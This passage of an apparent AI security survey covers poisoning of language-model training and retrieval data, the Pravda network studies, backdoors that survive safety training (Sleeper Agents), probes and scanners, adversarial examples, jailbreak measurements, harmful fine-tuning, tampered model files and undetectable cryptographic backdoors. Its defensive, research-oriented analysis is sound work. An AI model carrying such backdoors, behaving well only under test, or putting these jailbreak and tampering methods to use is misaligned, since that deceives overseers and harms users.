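Developers often get fine-tuning examples from contractors, volunteers or users, any of whom could be an attacker. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) describe earlier work in which about 100 poisoned examples, spread across many tasks, made a model fail whenever a certain politician's name appeared. The examples looked harmless to human inspectors.

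Their own experiment used a dialect as the trigger. They fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with toxic replies to prompts in African American Vernacular English. With 1% of the data poisoned, the smallest model became markedly more toxic when prompted in that dialect, while its replies to the same prompts in standard English changed comparatively little. A reviewer checking the prompts for strange words would have found none, but the toxic replies were visible in the training data.

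Someone who rates answers for reinforcement learning can poison the data without writing anything. In the RankPoison attack, also described by Abbas and colleagues, a malicious rater reversed some preferences, and the model learned to give unusually long answers when a trigger was present. More ambitious attacks seem to need many bad ratings. As noted earlier, a general-purpose backdoor required poisoning about 5% of the preference data, so one rater among hundreds would probably struggle to install one.

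Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. The subliminal learning experiments by Clarke and colleagues show why such text is hard to screen. A filter for German text would have passed all of their poisoned examples, which were only lists of numbers. But the effect relied on the model that wrote the examples and the model trained on them being copies of the same model, which an attacker can't always arrange.

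### Documents that a chatbot looks up

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false article without having trained on it. The search tool puts the article into the context window and the model summarises it, with no change to the model's weights. This is retrieval poisoning, which some researchers call "RAG poisoning" after retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of fetching documents to help a model answer. A false or slanted claim is enough for retrieval poisoning, but if the article also contains an instruction to the model, it is an indirect prompt injection as well.

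Poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, which may be months later, and then it affects every copy of that model. A planted article can affect answers as soon as a search engine lists it, and stops affecting them once the search tool no longer returns it, unless an agent has saved its claim to memory.

Li and colleagues tested the effect with questions about territorial disputes. When they supplied a model with one country's state media, the model's answers moved towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with English-language articles, which those outlets write for foreign readers.

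The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) describes a fake video that appeared online on October 20, 2026 and made a false accusation against a candidate for the US Senate. Researchers linked the video to a Russian group known as Storm-1516. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. It was too new to be in any model's training data, so the chatbots must have found it through search. It isn't clear whether the group was targeting chatbots or simply benefited from them.

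### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison chatbots is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to the paper *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Because the network published so much for so few readers, researchers suspected that its intended audience was software. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, called the tactic "LLM grooming".

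In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. It reported that 33% of the answers repeated the false claims. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard's explanation was that the network floods both search results and web crawlers. That explanation combines two routes that need different remedies.

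*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 audit in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputed the result. It criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. In the audit's own test, only 5% of answers supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, nearly all of them from Copilot and nearly all in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The audit attributed these citations to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little reliable material, rather than to manipulation.

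These explanations are compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes the suspected tactic as targeting data voids. According to the audit, successful grooming would produce citations across all kinds of question, but a propagandist should expect to do best where there are no competing sources. The concentration of citations on narrow questions is therefore little evidence of anyone's intentions, and better evidence that ordinary users seldom see this material.

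In a 2026 study reported in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics that it had already established lacked mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed answers about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election.

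| Study | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots on 15 false stories from Pravda | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Four chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited Pravda |
| Demos, July 2026 | Five models, 3,000 answers on one organisation's claims | About one in six supported or amplified the claim |
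| GDI, October 2026 | Two models, 128 answers each on data voids | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a caveat |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Four assistants, 18,263 answers on an election | Pravda made up 1% of citations to hostile-state sources |

The results depend heavily on the questions. GDI's 70% includes answers that named the source or cast doubt on the claim. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude Sonnet 5 presented it as true in 28% and Mistral Large in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers on contested claims. Those questions were chosen to be difficult, so the Latvian study is a better guide to what a voter might see. In that study, 34.6% of Russian-language answers cited a source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Most of these sources were openly Russian state media and institutions,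 and the answers were generally factual. Exposure to such sources did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute it mainly to how assistants select sources, not to coordinated interference.

None of these figures shows that the network has influenced a model through training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, is the best attempt to investigate that. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, held 37 of the network's English articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion items.

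DFRLab looked for signs of memorisation in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with downloadable weights, by giving it the opening of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model completed almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. DFRLab couldn't use the model to test for most Pravda articles, because they were published after its training data ended in December 2023. The model also failed to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so being in the archive does not guarantee that a model will learn a text.

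DFRLab nevertheless concludes that Pravda's presence will "almost certainly" skew future models, citing the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Changing what a model says about a war that thousands of other sources also describe is a different task, and in Graf and colleagues' experiments, clean fine-tuning removed most of a planted bias from the larger models. DFRLab's concern is more reasonable for languages with few other sources.

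On this evidence, Pravda reaches chatbots through search, mostly on obscure topics, and matters much less than Russia's open state media. Its influence through training is untested.

### Has anyone poisoned a deployed model?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker poisoned the training data of a deployed frontier model. The RT article that Llama memorized is not such a case, because it shows that propaganda got into the training data but not that RT wrote it for that purpose or that it changed the model's answers to ordinary questions. *Gaperon*'s and *Apertus*'s own developers inserted the backdoors in those models.

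The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it, and a working backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

### Screening the data

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* sorts defences by when they act. Before training, developers can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can favour reliable examples or limit the influence of the rest. Afterwards, they can examine the finished model or train it further.

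Hashes detect any change to a file after the dataset's makers computed the hash, but most changes on the web are benign. Carlini and colleagues checked 3.3 million images collected in 2018 and found 2.9 million still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites had resized or re-encoded the others. A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still online. Looser hashes tolerate resizing, but an attacker can craft an image that passes them. Hashes also can't detect content that was already poisoned when the makers first collected it.

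Carlini and colleagues proposed waiting before finalising each copy of Wikipedia, so that volunteers' corrections could still be applied. They estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. An edit that looks valid to a human reader would still end up in the copy.

Provenance records show where each item came from and when. FineWeb's web addresses are a simple example, which Li and colleagues used to pick out the state media. A developer who learns that a site is hostile can use such records to find and delete its pages before the next training run. But the web as a whole has no trusted copy to compare against, and Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best". Material also spreads between sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found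 that the network's links had reached sites with much better reputations.

Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text, which should make a model less likely to memorise it. FineWeb is deduplicated within each crawl but not across crawls. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in it, and calculated that removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million. Deduplication does little against an attacker who writes a few hundred different documents, and the simplest backdoors seem to need no more than that.

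Filtering removes material by source or content. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a training set that excluded domains under EU sanctions and the Pravda network, with Russian-language text also filtered by topic. Its developers knew of no earlier effort to filter out state propaganda in this way. A list of domains catches only sites that someone has identified, and filtering can remove a large share of the data in small languages. Removing all state media from the Uyghur data would delete more than a sixth of it, including independent reporting.

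*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass content filters and still make a model misaligned.

Blocking a hostile site should be easier in a search tool, because it doesn't require retraining the model. GDI tested this on Claude with a blocklist of 191 sites. The list reduced the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed. There were 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show an effect either way. One possible reason is that sites outside the list repeated the same claims.

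### Searching the model and training it further

A developer who suspects a backdoor but cannot find the poisoned data can examine the model instead. This is difficult because the possible triggers are almost unlimited and the model behaves normally without the right one.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then tests which fragments cause the unusual internal activity associated with a trigger. It identified 36 of 41 models that the researchers had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest models tested had 14 billion weights. The scanner needs access to the weights, so a customer who only rents a model through the internet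 cannot use it. It also works less well when the triggered behaviour varies, as with writing insecure code, than when the model always outputs the same phrase.

Defenders cannot always rely on further training to remove a backdoor they have not found. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers deliberately trained models with backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave another. The researchers then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers have provoked. The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

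The researchers had installed these backdoors directly, with far more control over training than an outsider would have. Results on poisoned pretraining data are mixed. Clean training barely affected the command-running backdoor of Hu and colleagues, removed only one of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, and slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor of Souly and colleagues.

Adding clean data to the poisoned set is not a dependable defence either, since Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples of the same task can strengthen a backdoor. They mixed in the clean data from the start, so their result does not show that training on clean data afterwards would also strengthen it.

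Another Anthropic team, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), had more success with detection than with removal. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, they trained a probe on the models' internal activity that detected almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. They cautioned that backdoors made for an experiment may be easier to detect than ones that arise in other ways. A developer can use such a probe to block the output, but the backdoor stays in the weights. To be sure of removing it, the developer would have to identify the poisoned documents and retrain from scratch without them.

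## Model manipulation through crafted inputs and altered weights

An attacker who had no influence on a model's training can still manipulate the finished model by giving it a crafted input or by changing the model itself.

A model's output is a function *f*(*x*; θ) of its input *x* and its weights θ. A crafted input changes *x* and affects only the requests that contain it, while tampering changes θ and can affect everyone who uses that copy of the model. Anyone who can send a model an input can try a crafted one, but tampering requires a way to reach the weights, the files or the computer's memory.

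### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. For an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would make a network answer *l*:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*.

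They could solve this only approximately, but they found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although it had recognised the originals correctly. Random noise had much less effect. When noise roughly 16 times as strong as the crafted changes made handwritten digits hard for people to read, the network still classified about half of them correctly, but it misclassified every digit with the crafted changes.

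A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a very simple classifier has this weakness. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature *x*<sub>*i*</sub> by a weight *w*<sub>*i*</sub> and adds up the results. Suppose it answers "cat" if the total score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker who can change each feature by at most *e* raises the score most by adding *e* wherever the weight is positive and subtracting *e* wherever it is negative. Each feature then adds *e*|*w*<sub>*i*</sub>|, so the score rises by

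*e* × Σ|*w*<sub>*i*</sub>|.

With 1,000 weights whose absolute values average 0.1, and *e* = 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1. An image with a score of −0.8 would switch from dog to cat, although no feature changed by more than 0.01. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical shift for weights that are all 0.1 in size would be 0.01 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The crafted shift grows in proportion to the number of features, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number, so the gap is much larger for a photograph, which has hundreds of thousands of features.

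A neural network is not linear, but it responds to a small enough change almost as if it were. The gradient of its loss *J* gives the effect of each pixel on the error, and the attacker moves every pixel by *e* in the direction that increases it:

*x*′ = *x* + *e* · sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *J*).

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, because it needs only one gradient calculation. It is exact for a linear classifier. With *e* set to a quarter of the range from black to white, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read digits altered by that much. In their best-known demonstration, a change of 0.007 was enough to make a model misclassify a colour photograph.

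*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that claim and found that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in regions where the network follows different linear rules. The network was also less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The linear explanation therefore accounts for the failures of linear classifiers and gives a way to attack deeper networks with little computation, but it does not fully explain why deeper networks fail.

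Altering each pixel of a digital file is easier than altering what a camera sees, because a physical change has to work from different angles and in different light. Such changes have still worked in several tests. Vassilev and colleagues list cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane, road-sign classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limits, and face recognition misidentify people wearing glasses.

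### Transfer between models

The gradient method requires the model's weights, which most attackers don't have. Attackers without the weights can sometimes craft the input on a different model and use it on the target, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues made examples for one digit-reading network and gave them to another of a different size. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong, but made no errors on images with stronger random noise. In the opposite direction, the error rate was 6.6%. Examples also transferred between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images.

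Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights partly lines up with another's. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also describes transfer between different machine-learning techniques and even between models with different tasks, such as one that outlines objects and one that detects them.

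People can also use public models to develop attacks that transfer to private ones. According to *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop interview, jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models worked directly on leading commercial systems. Transfer isn't reliable, though. In the Gray Swan competition, no attacks transferred from Qwen3 VL to Claude Opus 4.5.

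### Training against the attack

The main defence for image models is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data and keeps generating new ones as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a digit classifier's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the rate at 86% to 90%, because random changes almost never resemble the changes that most mislead the model.

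Stronger attacks soon followed, so models are now tested against a standard set of several attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results for 186 adversarially trained models published up to 2024. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes. Each colour value has 256 levels. The last column compares each model's accuracy on unaltered images with that of a normally trained network of the same or a similar design.

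| Images | Largest change allowed | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 levels | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Adversarial training helps a great deal. A normally trained network scores close to zero under these attacks, while the best CIFAR-10 model in the collection reached 75.3%. But such models make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and Bunzel points out that papers on robustness seldom report how many. Newer measurements are similar. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested a group of ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 photographs, and one of the better ones fell from 79.1% to 53.1% under attack. After more than ten years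 of research, changes that people can hardly see still make these models misclassify a large share of images.

### Why text is harder to search

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure the effect, but can only change a token by replacing it with another, and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of that replacement. The search space is also enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>141</sup> sequences of 30 tokens.

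Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested the best methods of the time for finding adversarial text on three language models. The attacker could alter up to 30 tokens to make the model output a particular toxic phrase. When those tokens came right after the ordinary question, the stronger method succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some.

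The low success rate reflected the weakness of the search methods at least as much as any strength the model gained from safety training. When the researchers set up cases in which they knew from brute force that a successful input existed, the methods still failed to find it. A model that survives a weak search may therefore still be vulnerable to many inputs.

The same team had little difficulty attacking models that also accepted images. A typical vision-language model converts an image into vectors and processes them alongside the vectors for the text, so an attacker can influence the output by gradually adjusting the image. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) compared text and image attacks on MiniGPT-4. The text attack was less effective than an image attack limited to small changes, even though it used 12 times as much computation and didn't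 have to be inconspicuous. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, researchers have since used altered images to make models leak conversations or write needlessly long answers.

### Jailbreaks as worst-case inputs

Jailbreaks pose the same problem for language models. An ordinary safety test estimates how often a model gives harmful answers to typical requests. Resistance to jailbreaks depends on the worst input somebody can find, so a model that does very well on average can still fail badly.

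Models learn to refuse harmful requests from a finite number of examples. They also refuse many new requests, but comply with some that are phrased in unfamiliar ways. Carlini and colleagues noticed that once a reply had begun with harmful text, the model usually continued it, so an attack only has to affect the start of the answer. Successful inputs have included role-play, persuasion and strings of characters that are meaningless to people.

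Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that jailbreaks are harder to study than adversarial images. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original, because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog proves nothing. A jailbreak has no such limit, because the model should never give the harmful answer, whatever the input. Researchers therefore can't train or test a model against a well-defined set of allowed changes, the way they can with images.

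The other difficulty is deciding what counts as success. A wrong label is easy to recognise, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and an answer can sound alarming but be useless. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tests three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful goals, therefore counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agree. Claims of success are still disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, and that Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

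The best-defended systems have become much harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took experts about 40 times as much effort. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as roughly ten minutes and seven hours. The institute had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models for jailbreaks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated cost of finding one ranged from $58 to more than $14,000.

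Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Even at 1.4%, an attacker would have about a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts if the attempts were independent, which they probably aren't.

Much of the protection in these results comes from separate filters that check inputs and outputs, so the results do not show that the models themselves have become robust in the sense that researchers once hoped for with images. As with prompt injection, general capability explains little of the difference between models, and the UK institute mostly credits each developer's work on safeguards. The filters run on the developer's computers, so they do not protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

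### Harmful fine-tuning

An attacker can change a model cheaply by training it a little more. This requires either the weights or an account with a fine-tuning service, in which the developer trains a private copy on the customer's examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), and the model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though by less.

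A small number of examples is enough because the model already has the knowledge, and the attacker only has to undo its tendency to refuse. The UK AI Security Institute confirms that basic techniques cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models. Davies estimates that these models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the customer's data, test the resulting model and keep its filters running, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues got harmful training data past such screening. Once weights have been downloaded, nothing can stop the owner of the computer from training them further. Some developers have tried removing dangerous material from the pretraining data so that further training can recover less of it. The UK institute calls the early evidence for this approach encouraging but is unsure how well it works in practice.

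Other researchers have tried to build models that resist fine-tuning. Rando and colleagues are sceptical, because the attacker here can change the weights as well as the input, and a model often has a thousand times as many weights as input values. A defence may only block one training method, while another method or a different learning rate still works. Many published defences have failed in later tests.

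### Edited copies of a model

Developers distribute a model as a checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights. An attacker who can replace a checkpoint on its way to the user, or persuade people to download a counterfeit, can give them an altered model without accessing the developer's systems. The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT* (2023). The company edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to output the false claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon, and uploaded the result to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name that differed by one letter from the real developer's. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark.

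Testing is a poor defence against a model altered to state a false fact, because a user would have to ask about that fact. Checking the model file against a published hash, as with datasets, is much better. But an attacker who controls the download page can replace the hash too.

Model signing lets users detect changes to a model's files. The developer computes a hash of every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key, and the user checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for altered files. The Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025.

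A signature proves who released a model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe, because a developer can knowingly or unknowingly sign a model that contains a backdoor. It also helps only if users check it and know which name to expect. The counterfeit of GPT-J, for example, could have carried a valid signature from its own uploader.

Without a trusted original to compare against, the user has to search the weights for signs of tampering. Microsoft's backdoor scanner relies on models memorizing their poisoned training examples. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no such examples to find, so a clean result from that scanner would be weak evidence that the weights had not been edited.

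### Model files that run code

Opening some model files can run an attacker's code on the computer. Python's widely used "pickle" format stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and those steps can include running other programs. The attacker only needs to get someone to load the file. Python's documentation warns people to unpickle only data they trust.

In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, at least one of which gave an outsider remote control of the machine that loaded it. Some of the uploads may have been researchers' experiments. This is ordinary malware delivered in a model file, and the model itself may work perfectly.

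This kind of tampering also has the most complete remedy. The safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading such a file runs no code from it. Since early 2025, PyTorch, the main software library for building models, has by default blocked arbitrary code in the files it loads. Hosting sites scan files in older formats for suspicious instructions, but the scanners miss some. None of these measures protects against bad weights, which can still be stored in a safe format.

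### Poisoned updates in federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everybody's data in one place. Each participant, perhaps a phone or a hospital, trains a copy on its own data and sends back the change in the weights. The server averages the changes, so *n* participants who send *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*n*</sub> move the shared model by

(*u*<sub>1</sub> + … + *u*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n*.

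A participant can send any numbers, including ones no honest training would produce. Averaging *n* contributions divides each by *n*, but a participant can cancel this out by making its change *n* times larger. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues used this method on a model that predicts the next word a person will type. An attacker who controlled 8 of 80,000 participants could make the model suggest a chosen word about half the time in a chosen context. An attacker who could only poison the participants' data would have needed to control 400 of them for the same result.

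The server can limit the size of any one contribution, or use the median for each weight instead of the mean. If 99 participants send changes near 0 and one sends 100, the mean is about 1 but the median is still about 0. These defenses are weaker against an attacker who controls many participants or makes small changes over many rounds. They also work less well when honest participants have very different data, because a hospital with unusual data can look like an attacker. Many systems encrypt individual contributions to protect privacy, which makes them harder for the server to inspect.

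### Flipped bits in memory

A computer stores each weight as a string of ones and zeros, and one wrong bit can change its value greatly. In a common 8-bit format, flipping the first bit turns 5 into −123. An attacker can cause such errors on some memory chips through an effect called Rowhammer, in which repeatedly reading one row of memory disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. The attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the model, which can happen in a cloud service because different customers sometimes share a machine.

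The choice of which bits to flip in a model's weights matters, just as the choice of which pixels to change in an image does. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) calculated that flipping 13 of 93 million bits would reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, whereas 100 random flips would reduce it by less than one percentage point. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar caused actual bit flips on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card, and a single flip could reduce a model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

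A signature gives no protection here, because the file was intact when the computer loaded it. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits but somewhat reduces speed and capacity. Operators can also recheck the weights in memory periodically and avoid sharing hardware with strangers. Both experiments mostly destroyed accuracy, which the owner would soon notice. Changing the model's behaviour subtly would require more precise control over which bits flip.

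### Backdoors that nobody can detect

All these attacks leave some trace for a defender who has the right reference copy or tool. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a malicious trainer could plant a backdoor that no test would reveal. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

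The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient, by the usual standard in cryptography, if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. The paper's two main constructions have different guarantees.

| | Signature construction | Random-feature construction |
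|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| What the attacker changes | The network, by adding a hidden check | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Who cannot detect it | A tester who can only query the model | A tester with the weights and the training data |
| Can an observer copy a backdoored input? | No | Yes, one example reveals the key |

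The first construction uses digital signatures, which also protect model files. The attacker adds a component to the network that treats part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's normal answer. Finding an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would require forging a signature, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the extra component from someone who inspects the weights, but that person still could not work out an input that activates it.

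In the second construction, the trainer uses the agreed method and data, and cheats only when drawing the random numbers that set the network's first layer. These look like ordinary random numbers but contain a hidden pattern. Because of this pattern, adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every feature, and so reverses the decision. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid and which cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction for another simple kind of network relies instead on the assumed hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

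The result also limits what anyone can certify about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. A malicious trainer could still produce a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from one of those, but in which anyone with the key could find an adversarial example for every input. A model from an untrusted trainer could therefore pass every robustness test and still be unsafe.

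Goldwasser and colleagues say their results suggest that the risk of malicious backdoors is "real and likely widespread". The proofs establish only that a dishonest trainer could plant one. They give no evidence that anyone has, and they don't apply to accidental backdoors. The stronger guarantee covers small networks whose random first layer stays fixed, whereas training changes every layer of a modern language model. The paper leaves open whether that backdoor would survive such training.

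A backdoor that cannot be detected may still be removable. A client can average the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input, which cancels any backdoor that relies on changes smaller than the noise. This fails if the attacker knows the noise level and uses larger changes. A client can also supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, though producing that proof takes far more computation than the training. Further training is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but standard gradient training leaves it unchanged.

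### Is a learned backdoor data poisoning or model manipulation?

A backdoor learned from poisoned data fits several descriptions, because the attacker added examples to a dataset, training on them changed the weights, and somebody later activates the backdoor with a crafted input containing a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning, model poisoning and evasion as separate classes, which are most clearly distinguished by what the attacker controlled. If the attacker changed only the data and the developer's own training changed the weights, the attack is data poisoning. Using the trigger is a second step, which anyone who knows it can take.

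The defences that can work depend on whether the attacker poisoned the training data or altered the checkpoint after release. Model signing detects a checkpoint altered after release, but a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the backdoored model. Screening the training data might catch the poison, but it would not detect a counterfeit checkpoint.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found that the boundary matters in theory too. If a backdoor's trigger is a secret rule rather than a fixed word, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, the training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs could learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for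 the model, and the attack fails. Such a backdoor therefore can't have the one-sided secrecy of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, which enter through the random numbers or the weights.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the rule depended on a key as hard to recover as a cryptographic one.

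The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and getting them is usually the hard part. It also excludes attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs, and not just their labels, to the secret. Within those limits, the result is encouraging for defence against poisoned data, and it makes the identity of the trainer more important. A contractor who both chooses the data and delivers the weights could poison the data or alter the weights directly, and the client may be unable to tell which. For the client, either counts as model manipulation, because inspecting the dataset would not rule out a direct change to the weights.

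## Why automation makes attacks cheaper

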